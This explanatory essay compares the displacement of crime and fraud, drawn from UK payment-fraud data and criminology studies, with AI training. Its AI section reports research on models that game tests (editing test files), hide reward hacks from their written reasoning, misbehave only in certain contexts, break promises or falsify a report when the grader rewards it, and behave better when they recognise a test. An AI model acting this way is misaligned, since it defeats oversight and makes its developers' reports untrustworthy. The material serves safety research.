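Fraud can also move away from the payments that a bank monitors well. The usual example is the chip card. Criminals used to copy cards' magnetic stripes onto fake cards, and chips made this much harder. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking trade body UK Finance, credits chips with a decline in counterfeit card fraud since 2008. But remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online or by phone, needs no physical card.

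| UK-issued cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card losses | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Counterfeit card cases | 108,597 | 18,477 |
| Remote purchase losses | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| Remote purchase cases | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |

These figures give little support to the idea that chips drove counterfeiters online. Counterfeit cases fell by about 90,000 while remote cases rose by 1.76 million, so even if a remote fraud had replaced every missing counterfeit, that would explain only about 5% of the rise. People also shop online far more than they did, which gives criminals more card details to steal and more places to use them. The figures don't rule the idea out, though, because remote purchases already made up 70% of card fraud losses in 2016, and much of any shift probably happened before then.

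There is better evidence for two other kinds of displacement. UK Finance reports that criminals typically use counterfeit British cards in countries that have not yet adopted chips. A copied stripe works only where the terminal does not require the chip, so the fraud's new location suggests that chips displaced it.

Banks also began to require one-time passcodes for many online purchases, and criminals began to trick customers into revealing them. This is displacement by method, since criminals would have no reason to steal passcodes if banks did not ask for them, but it was incomplete. The average loss in a remote purchase case fell from £300 to £132, which UK Finance attributes to the extra checks. Total losses hardly changed because criminals defrauded more than twice as many cards. Banks refund nearly all of this money, but each victim still has to report the fraud and have a card cancelled.

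### From stolen details to persuaded customers

A criminal who cannot get past the bank's checks can persuade the customer to make the payment. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. It includes fake investments, goods that never arrive and callers who pretend to be the police. Many of the signs a monitor checks for are missing because the customer logs in on the usual device and enters the right passcode.

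UK Finance (2026) says that investment in detection has reduced unauthorised fraud while scams have grown. The 2025 figures fit this account, but those for earlier years fit it less well.

| Losses, £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 783.8 | 730.4 | 726.9 | 708.7 | 744.2 | 703.4 |
| Authorised | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

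If criminals were simply moving from one kind of fraud to the other, one kind should have risen as the other fell. This happened in 2021 and 2025, but both fell in 2022 and 2023, and both rose in 2024.

Attempted unauthorised fraud, counting both the amount banks prevented and the amount lost, rose by about 6% in 2025, to £2.4 billion. Banks prevented £1.68 billion of it, 11% more than the year before. Better detection may still have persuaded some criminals to switch to other kinds of fraud, but others more than replaced them.

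The gap widened in the first half of 2026, when authorised losses from scams rose by 22% to £316 million and unauthorised losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Authorised losses rose by about £57 million while unauthorised losses fell by about £7 million, so the fall can account for only a small part of the rise.

A similar shift took place among the scams. In some, the customer means to pay a real solicitor or supplier, but the criminal substitutes another account. Banks can often catch these by checking whether the name matches the account. Losses from this type fell by about £21 million in 2025. In others, the customer pays the person they meant to pay, who turns out to be a fraud, so a name check does not help. Losses from these rose by £113 million. Criminals had good reason to move from the first type to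 the second, but the fall in losses was less than a fifth of the rise.

These totals show that two things happened in the same year, but not whether offenders moved from one kind of fraud to another. AI tools that make scams more convincing would raise the scam figures even if no bank had improved its monitoring. The boundary between the categories is also unclear. A loss is unauthorised if a caller obtains a passcode and makes the payment, but authorised if the caller persuades the victim to make it. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports that newer scams increasingly blur this distinction, so part of any shift may come from how banks classify the cases.

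### What one bank can see

Suppose a customer of bank A sends £5,000 to a scammer. The money goes to a mule, someone who lets criminals use their account, at bank B. Within minutes it moves to a second mule at bank C. Bank A sees a customer pay somebody new, bank B sees money arrive and leave, and bank C sees an ordinary transfer from another bank. The activity at each bank may score below the threshold, although anyone who saw all three banks' records would be suspicious.

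If bank B notices and closes the account, the scammer can use another mule at bank D. Like a Foodstuffs store that bars a thief, bank B cannot tell whether the scammer has stopped or moved elsewhere.

British banks exchanged more than 929,000 intelligence records through UK Finance in 2025. UK Finance estimates that this saved £4.9 million, or about £5 a record. That is little compared with fraud losses of £1.28 billion, though the estimate may not include frauds that criminals abandoned.

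Project Aurora, published in 2023 by the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, tested a more ambitious approach. Its researchers generated artificial data on people, companies and payments, hid money-laundering schemes in it, and compared monitoring by single institutions with monitoring across a country and across borders. Some versions used encryption or shared what models had learned, so that banks would not have to hand over their customers' data. Monitoring that combined information and analysed networks of payments found up to three times as many complex schemes as conventional rules at a single bank, with up to 80% fewer false alarms.

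Data sharing may not explain all of Aurora's improvement. HSBC reported gains of a similar size from replacing its rules while using only its own data, so some of the improvement probably came from better software. The researchers had also designed the schemes they were looking for. Real launderers would learn what the shared system could detect and might move to institutions or countries outside it. But because the data was artificial, the researchers knew about every scheme and could count the ones each method missed, which no bank can do with real customers.

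### Making both banks pay

Until October 2024, the bank that received a scam payment usually paid nothing towards the victim's loss. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code on refunding their own customers. In 2023, the code's signatories refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, while most other firms refunded only 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

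The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) then made refunds to fraud victims compulsory for most domestic bank transfers by individuals, very small businesses and charities. The sending bank normally has to refund the victim within five business days, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was seriously careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover international payments, payments to crypto exchanges or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

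The receiving bank's share of the loss in the threshold formula rose from zero to half, which gave that bank a financial reason to look for mules among its own customers. The share also rose sharply for sending banks outside the code. A sending bank that already refunded most victims could pay less per scam than before, because the receiving bank now paid half.

Frontier Economics, a consultancy that the PSR hired, collected data from firms that handle 95% of these transfers. It found that scam losses in the rule's first year were about 21%, or £73 million, lower than in 2023. UK Finance reported that scam losses rose by 19% in 2025, but it assigns a scam to the month when a bank closed the case, while Frontier uses the month when the scam happened. Victims of investment scams take up to 18 months on average to report them, so many of the losses in UK Finance's 2025 total date from before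 the rule. Because of this delay, Frontier could not yet judge the rule's effect on investment scams, which cause the largest losses.

The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and relied on interviews and differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52–94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Frontier takes this as a sign that the rule worked, since the worst firms had the most to lose.

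Campbell's regression artifact would produce a similar pattern, because firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. But it probably does not explain most of the improvement. The worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to all their transfers, and that gap is too large and lasting to be mainly bad luck. Some mules may also have moved from the worst firms to better ones, which would exaggerate the improvement at the worst firms. However, such moves would not change the market total, which also fell.

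### Where the scams may have gone

Losses from international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. They had been fairly stable for the three years before. Most of the people Frontier interviewed thought that scammers were at least partly changing payment routes. Together, the timing, the exemption and the interviews are stronger evidence of displacement than the trend alone. However, Frontier could not estimate how much of the increase the rule had caused. If it caused all £39 million, the net reduction would be £34 million a year, a little under half of the headline figure.

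Scams through crypto exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million. That growth began in 2023, before the regulator had settled the details of the rule, so the rule cannot have caused all of it. Most of these scams are already in Frontier's total, so subtracting them from the £73 million would count them twice.

More recent figures are less encouraging. UK Finance counted 25% more scam cases in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Late reporting explains less of this rise, since 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice when the goods don't arrive. PSR (2026) counted 58,400 reimbursable claims closed in the first quarter of 2026, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. Scams may therefore be growing mainly in payments the rule doesn't cover. The consumer group Which? (2026) reports sharp increases in international transfers and in transfers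 within the same bank, both of which are exempt. But the two counts cover different periods, and neither shows what would have happened without the rule.

### A cause or a cost

The rule raised the share of scam losses that banks refunded from 54% to 65%. The PSR's figure of 88% leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible. For every £100 that scammers took before the rule, banks refunded £54 and victims bore £46. After a 21% fall in scams, scammers took £79, of which banks refunded roughly £51 and victims bore about £28. Frontier likewise found that the total refund bill had not changed.

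If the rule had only moved the cost, the refund bill would have gone up. It stayed level because there was less fraud to refund, most likely because banks had tightened their controls with customer warnings, payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money. A scam needs an account to receive the money, so a bank that finds mule accounts removes something scammers depend on, and in that sense the rule addressed one of the causes of fraud.

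Frontier estimates that the controls cost banks an additional £44–56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. Adding the likely effect on scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracting the whole rise in international scams, gives a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true figure is probably positive, because scams would have grown without the rule. These figures exclude the distress of being deceived, which a refund does not remove.

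There is little sign so far that guaranteed refunds have made customers careless or encouraged false claims, as some feared they would. In a survey in January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and the claims that banks rejected because they had established that the customer was lying made up just 0.5% of all claims by value. But a few firms told Frontier that they suspected more false claims than they could prove, and carelessness could increase as more people hear about the refunds.

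The rule did not change how scammers find their victims. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases began on online platforms, some with scam advertisements like those on Facebook, and another 16% began with calls or texts. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for prevention. It has an interest in this because it represents the banks that pay now, but platforms do pay no share of the refund, just as receiving banks paid none before October 2024. The regulator planned to open a formal consultation on the rule in December 2026, according to PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

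## Penalising visible misbehaviour when training AI models

AI developers reduce recorded misbehaviour too, by training it out of their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can often read how a model reached a solution. Sometimes the model used reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might edit the tests so that the broken program passes.

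A training score changes the model directly, whereas a supermarket's log of thefts affects thieves only if somebody acts on it. The developer also both chooses the score and builds the model. If the score penalises visible signs of a shortcut, training may produce a model that takes fewer shortcuts, or one that takes just as many but shows fewer signs of them.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

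Google described an accident of this kind in October 2026. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| What Google measured | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
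| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

The model used hacking-related words 61% less often than at the start. This figure is not a share of solutions or of shortcuts. The last row is a share of the shortcuts the model took, so it does not show how many it took. A developer that only searched the reasoning for signs of cheating would have seen them fall by 61% and probably reported a success.

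Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the features in the second row are a fair guide, it took about 1,260 at the end, 459 of them (36.4%) silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell by 10%, from 888 to 801. Even if the total had stayed at 1,000, the mentioned ones would have fallen by only 28%. Most of the 61% fall must therefore have another source, such as the model using fewer telltale words about each shortcut.

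In a comparable Google run, the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run, but weaker evidence about what caused the 26% rise, since reinforcement learning can make shortcuts more common without any such penalty. The result also comes from one small run that Google analysed afterwards, not from a planned experiment. Cheng notes that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, so the same mistake might have a different effect on other models.

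*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that follows this policy will keep reading about shortcuts, and its figures will look worse than those of a competitor that trains its model not to mention them. But it can still use the reasoning to find the tasks that reward cheating.

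### Good behaviour in chat and bad behaviour elsewhere

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had begun to misbehave more widely after it learned to reward hack in the company's real training tasks. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks, where a model acts by using tools. The researchers called this context-dependent misalignment. Anyone who tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

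Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for the same pattern in smaller experiments. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on examples of bad behaviour, such as code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. Earlier work had shown that this can make a model praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers tried several ways of preventing the wider misbehaviour, then tested each model once with standard questions and once with a cue that resembled the bad examples. For insecure code, the cue was usually a request to format the answer as Python code. Where users in the training examples had requested the code for teaching, the cue was a user's note about preparing class materials.

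| Training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 examples of good behaviour | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

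The cue can be innocuous. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

The third row of the table is the closest to what Anthropic did, because the good examples came after the bad ones, and it shows by far the smallest effect. Misaligned answers were about ten times as common with the cue as without it, but even with the cue there were only about four in every thousand. In one model the researchers examined closely, they came mainly from two of the eight questions. The later training had also reduced misbehaviour under the cue, though less completely. The much larger figures come from mixing good and bad examples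 together, which is probably common in practice, since any bad examples that get into a developer's training data will be surrounded by good ones.

These experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas Anthropic's used reinforcement learning. The imitation experiments show that a model can pass a standard test and still misbehave often in other contexts, but their percentages are a poor guide to how often a commercial model would misbehave.

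### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model can also behave well because the grader rewards good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, this model does the same things as one that follows the developer's intentions, so nobody can tell them apart, and penalising misbehaviour doesn't separate them either.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The experiment had four steps:

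1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They generated a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership.
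4. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

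A developer that tested only the second copy of the late version would have seen the model keep its word 91% of the time. The first copy's results show that little of that honesty would remain if the grader rewarded something else. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator.

The late version may simply have absorbed the documents better, but an earlier experiment by Højmark and colleagues makes this less likely. It had the same design but used preferences that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model sided more and more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and (fictional) EU law. When the documents set two of the others against each other, the gap hardly changed. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have widened those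 gaps too.

The evidence still comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on documents could also have changed the copies in unintended ways. Since these versions of o3 had no safety training, the 87% figure does not apply to the model OpenAI's customers used.

The experiments also show that someone reading a model's reasoning can miss behaviour aimed at the grader. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, the two versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of runs they took such an action without openly reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one.

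### When a model recognises a test

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. The models took fewer covert actions in tests afterwards, but the researchers cautioned that some of the improvement might have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

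Test recognition is a confounder, meaning it can change the result without any change in what the researchers want to measure. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it does not recognise a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests before safety training, the measured rate is 8.2%. If it recognises 80% afterwards, the rate is 2.8%. Misbehaviour appears to have fallen by about two-thirds, although the model behaves as it did before, both when it recognises a test and when it does not. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate would be 10% before and after the training.

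The 2025 study offers some evidence that this matters for training as well as for measurement. Højmark and colleagues report that their safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They regard this as preliminary support for the idea that such training may teach a model what the grader wants in particular settings without changing the model's preferences.

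Tests for this problem are also vulnerable to it. When researchers put the grader's preference directly into the instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one case treated the conflict with the user's wishes as a test and wrote the code the way the user wanted, which would count in its favour. Højmark and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it shows only that this can happen. This behaviour is one reason they taught their models about the grader through documents. They warn that more capable models may come to recognise that method too.

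The same doubt applies to reports that recent models cheat less. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with one of its standard set-ups. By December a report had found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Better training may well be the reason, but detected cheating would also fall if the models recognised more of the tests or cheated in ways that were harder to detect.

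### Remedies aimed at the cause

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the shortcut. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, deliberately rewarded it by training two models on coding tasks in which any solution that passed the tests earned a reward. Both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model's coding style followed the grader's preference. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The documents in this experiment never mentioned editing tests. Rewarding one shortcut apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general, so repairing a faulty task may prevent more than that one shortcut.

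Sometimes the problem is unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to show its "ability" at chess and had access to a chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, Astra used the program in none of five games.

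Five games are too few to show that the problem is gone, since a model that still used the program 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five. The definition may also have worked partly by revealing what the test was about. Still, a change from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is far too large to be luck. Some of what researchers count as cheating is probably a reasonable reading of a vague request.

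Anthropic's study tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that makes the shortcut acceptable. The model still learns the shortcut, but because taking it no longer breaks a rule, the model is less likely to learn rule-breaking in general. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's training.

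Their own results are less reassuring. They trained GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking facts that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the same format as the training examples. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in 1% of answers or fewer. But the rate was close to 100% when the researchers put the inoculating instruction back. Some models took on the Hitler persona again even when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character.

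A different instruction suppressed the persona in every model trained with it, and the persona returned only when a prompt used very similar wording. Results also improved when a model learned from its own answers, as it does in most reinforcement learning. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, repeating the inoculating instruction after such training produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the model had learned from another model's answers. Similar but harmless instructions produced none. Training a model on its own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B. Inoculation therefore seems useful in a setting like Anthropic's, provided the developer also tests the model with instructions that resemble those used in training.

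All these remedies depend on knowing which part of training causes the misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, proposes a way to calculate how much each training pressure contributes to the spread of a trait. If the method works on the largest models, a developer could identify which pressure makes cheating more common before deciding what to penalise.

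### How far the comparison with crime goes

Like displaced crime, the misbehaviour turns up where nobody is checking for it. A model that passes a test in chat but misbehaves in an agent task looks rather like a thief who avoids a shop with cameras and steals from one without them.

But most of these results do not show that an intervention *caused* the misbehaviour to appear somewhere else. Google's model took its shortcuts in the same tasks as before and mentioned fewer of them, so the accident is closer to under-reporting than to displacement. In Dubiński's experiment with 10,000 good examples, misbehaviour fell in both contexts, but by less in the one that resembled the original training, so the cure was incomplete. The Hitler experiment comes closest to displacement, because inoculation reduced the behaviour when the special instruction was absent, and the rate when it was present was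 higher afterwards.

Training changes a model, whereas a shop's cameras leave a thief the same person, who then decides where to steal next. What the model does in an unfamiliar setting may depend on which training examples that setting resembles, rather than on a decision to avoid a penalty. Watching more places is the remedy for a thief who moves elsewhere, but correcting the model may require different training examples.

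Developers can test copies of the same model under different conditions as often as they like, whereas criminologists can't observe the same burglar at the same moment on a street with cameras and on one without. Choosing the conditions is difficult, though, since few people testing a model trained on recipes would have thought to ask it about a fishing trip.

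## How often harm moves when one place is protected

A common objection to cameras, bans and patrols is that they only move harm elsewhere without reducing it. Criminologists have tested this for decades, almost always by studying measures that don't use AI, such as police patrols, better locks and street lighting. Their evidence therefore applies most directly to shop cameras and less directly to scams and posts, which can cross a border without anyone having to travel.

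### Counting the cases

Guerette and Bowers (2009) collected more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. In 102 of these, there was enough information to check for displacement or diffusion of benefits, often in several ways, which gave 574 observations. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, 26% of the observations showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion. That leaves about half with no sign of either. The Center breaks down 572 of them by type:

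| What could change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The near tie between displacement and diffusion in the last row depends on the first row. In the other four rows combined, 28% of observations showed displacement and 17% showed diffusion. An evaluator who checks the neighbouring streets, but not whether thieves changed their targets or hours, may therefore judge the results too favourably.

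The 26% is the share of observations in which the reviewers found any evidence "consistent with" displacement, not the share of prevented crime that moved. In the thirteen evaluations with enough data to compare the two amounts, less crime moved nearby, on average, than the programme had prevented, so there was still a net benefit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the percentages only as a general guide.

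Earlier reviews had similar results. Eck (1993) found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies, and Hesseling found no displacement in 40% of 55 studies.

Hot-spot policing sends extra officers to small places with a lot of crime. The Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes, last reviewed it in full in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019). The review covers 65 studies, published up to 2017, which contain 78 tests. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomised experiments. Crime in the surrounding streets was more likely to fall than to rise. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, notes that only one study found statistically significant displacement.

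Newer reviews agree. *Crime place policy and politics* (Abt, 2024) covers 17 systematic reviews of place-based measures and reports no substantial displacement to nearby areas. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, 2024) covers 59 tests of policing aimed at disorder and again finds that the benefits spread. The strongest effects came from programmes that worked with residents or tackled specific problems to change conditions at the location, which is closer to treating a cause than adding patrols is.

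These reviews show that suppressed crime does not always reappear elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence that it rarely does. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, point out that the typical hot-spot study had fewer than 30 treated places, and that many researchers checked for effects only one or two blocks away. In an earlier version of the Campbell review, eight of the 13 estimates of effects on nearby streets had p-values below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a thousand times. Blattman and colleagues consider this implausibly precise for such small studies, and think the true margin of error probably includes both a large rise in nearby crime (displacement) and a large fall (diffusion of benefits).

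### Patrols and street lights in Bogotá

Blattman and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in Bogotá. In 2016 the city's new mayor wanted to concentrate police and city services on the streets with the most crime, and the researchers persuaded the city to choose some of those streets at random. They published the results in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021). The detailed figures below come from the 2019 version, and some changed slightly before publication.

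The city and its police identified 1,919 street segments with moderate to high crime, out of 136,984 in the city. A segment is the stretch of street between two intersections. The researchers assigned 681 segments to extra patrols, 126 to better city services, 75 to both and 1,037 to neither.

The patrols lasted eight months. Officers made at least six more visits a day to each chosen segment, which raised patrol time there from 92 to 169 minutes a day. The city hired no additional officers, but for each chosen segment, every other segment in the patrol area lost only about a minute of patrol time a day. Arrests did not increase, so any fall in crime on the chosen streets came from people staying away or behaving differently, not from more people being in custody.

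The city services consisted mainly of repairing street lights and clearing rubbish. Contractors repaired lights on 41 of the 47 segments that needed it and cleaned 74 of the 123 that needed cleaning, and residents hardly noticed the work.

Crime on the treated streets fell a little or not at all. Street segments in the comparison group averaged 0.74 reported crimes each over eight months. Extra patrols reduced reported crime by an estimated 13%, and city services reduced it by an estimated 18%, but chance could easily explain either result. Together, these estimates amount to about 100 fewer reported crimes on the treated segments.

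Within 250 metres of a street with extra patrols, reported crime rose by an estimated 0.017 crimes per segment, or one additional crime for every 60 or so segments. Chance alone would produce a result like this about 11% of the time. But more than 52,000 segments were that close, so the tiny increase adds up to about 870 crimes. City services added another 40 or so. The researchers then combined the direct and nearby effects of both treatments:

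| Reported crimes in eight months | Best estimate of net effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crimes | Up 813 (2%) | Down 914 to up 1,926 |
| Property crimes | Up 990 (4%) | Down 316 to up 1,941 |
| Violent crimes | Down 177 (1%) | Down 894 to up 347 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults only | Down 60 (5%) | Down 176 to up 56 |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment did not establish that property crime rose or that violent crime fell. The evidence that the two responded differently is somewhat stronger (p = 0.07). Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who moves to another street still wants money, whereas someone who would have started a fight may have calmed down by the time they get there. According to the mayor's office, 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights.

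The published paper rules out a fall of more than 2% in the city's total crime. Without the programme, the 882 treated street segments would have had roughly 655 reported crimes, less than 2% of the city's total, so even eliminating all of them would not have produced a fall that large. The result therefore mainly rules out a large diffusion of benefits to the surrounding streets, which the earlier reviews had given the city reason to expect.

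The evidence for displacement also depends on the method. When the researchers counted the treated segments near each street, instead of only checking whether there were any, the estimated effect of patrols on nearby crime became slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. A simpler analysis that ignored the tendency of neighbouring streets to be near the same treated segments would have made displacement look large and highly significant.

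The 75 segments with both treatments had the clearest direct result. Reported crime fell by 57% in the 2019 version and by 45.6% in the published one, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*. By chance, these segments had more crime to begin with, and the 57% fall was not statistically significant without an adjustment for such differences. Blattman and colleagues estimate that giving both treatments to all 882 segments would have meant 373 fewer crimes on those streets but a net increase of 664 across the city.

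All these figures come from crimes reported to the police, who record only about a fifth of the total. If patrols had made residents more likely to report crimes, the figures would understate the benefit. The researchers surveyed about 24,000 people and found no difference in how likely people on treated and untreated streets were to report a crime.

The results from Bogotá may not apply even to the rest of Colombia. In a similar experiment in Medellín, the country's second-largest city, researchers found no displacement, and car thefts also fell in nearby hot spots.

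### When displacement is too thin to see

In an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Santiago Tobón, one of the researchers in Bogotá, gave an example of how displacement can go undetected. Suppose a city has 100 hot spots with ten crimes each, and patrols eliminate crime in 50 of them. The drop from ten to zero is easy to see. But if all 500 crimes move to neighbouring streets, and each hot spot has 20 of those, then 1,000 streets have half a crime more on average. An evaluator may not be able to tell that increase from ordinary variation, and may report no evidence of displacement even though the city has as much crime as before.

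The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that evaluators can also miss displacement if offenders move to an area where the evaluator cannot get data, or switch to crimes that are hard to detect or that victims rarely report, such as internet fraud and shoplifting. The reviews may therefore undercount displacement, and a review that finds none does not prove that none occurred.

Benefits spread thinly over many places are as easy to miss as harms spread the same way. Researchers evaluating the New Deal for Communities, a British programme for deprived neighbourhoods, examined 383 surrounding zones. They found that crime had moved into 2% of the zones and benefits had spread to 23%. The remaining 75% showed no sign of either, but small harms or benefits there could add up to more than the ones detected.

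### Safer gas and fewer suicides

Some of the best-known evidence that harm need not move comes from research on suicide in Britain. Household gas there once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, but the supply became far less toxic during the 1960s and 1970s. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by gas fell in every age and sex group between 1960 and 1971, as the carbon monoxide content fell. In England and Wales, they eventually fell almost to zero. Suicides by other methods did not rise by a corresponding amount, and the overall suicide rate fell by about 30%.

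Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, argued that if many people who wanted to die did not find another way, even with so serious a motive, it is easier to believe that opportunity is one of the causes of theft.

Safer gas seemed to reduce suicides less in Scotland and the Netherlands. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew argue that suicides by other methods happened to be rising there at the same time, which hid the benefit. But displacement would also produce a rise in other methods. Their explanation is plausible, because British suicides by other methods followed unemployment closely from 1955 to 1980, and unemployment was rising while the gas became safer. That correlation doesn't rule out displacement, though.

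The British case is good evidence that removing a means of harm can reduce harm without changing anyone's motives. It is a less reliable guide to theft, because a suicidal crisis can pass while a thief's need for money continues. The change also eventually reached nearly every home with gas, but a thief who avoids a supermarket with cameras can usually find one without them.

### What makes harm likely to move

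Clarke and Weisburd argue that offenders switch to another crime only when it offers about the same reward for little extra risk or effort. If they are right, crime is most likely to move under four conditions.

**Harm is more likely to move when the people involved are mobile and have a lasting motive.** Career criminals are more likely to look for another target than people who act on an opportunity or in anger, according to the Center. This fits the difference between property and violent crime in Bogotá. Drug trafficking also has a strong and lasting motive. When Mexican authorities stepped up enforcement against it, it moved to nearby municipalities, according to research cited by Blattman and colleagues.

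Harm is more likely to move when there is a close substitute for the protected target. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell and there was no sign of a move to bank robbery, which takes different skills and carries far greater risks.

Harm is more likely to move when switching is easy. In an experiment in India, drunk drivers learned where the police had set up checkpoints and took other roads, which required little more than a detour. For most street crime, switching gets harder with distance because offenders prefer places they know, so any displacement is most likely close to the original location.

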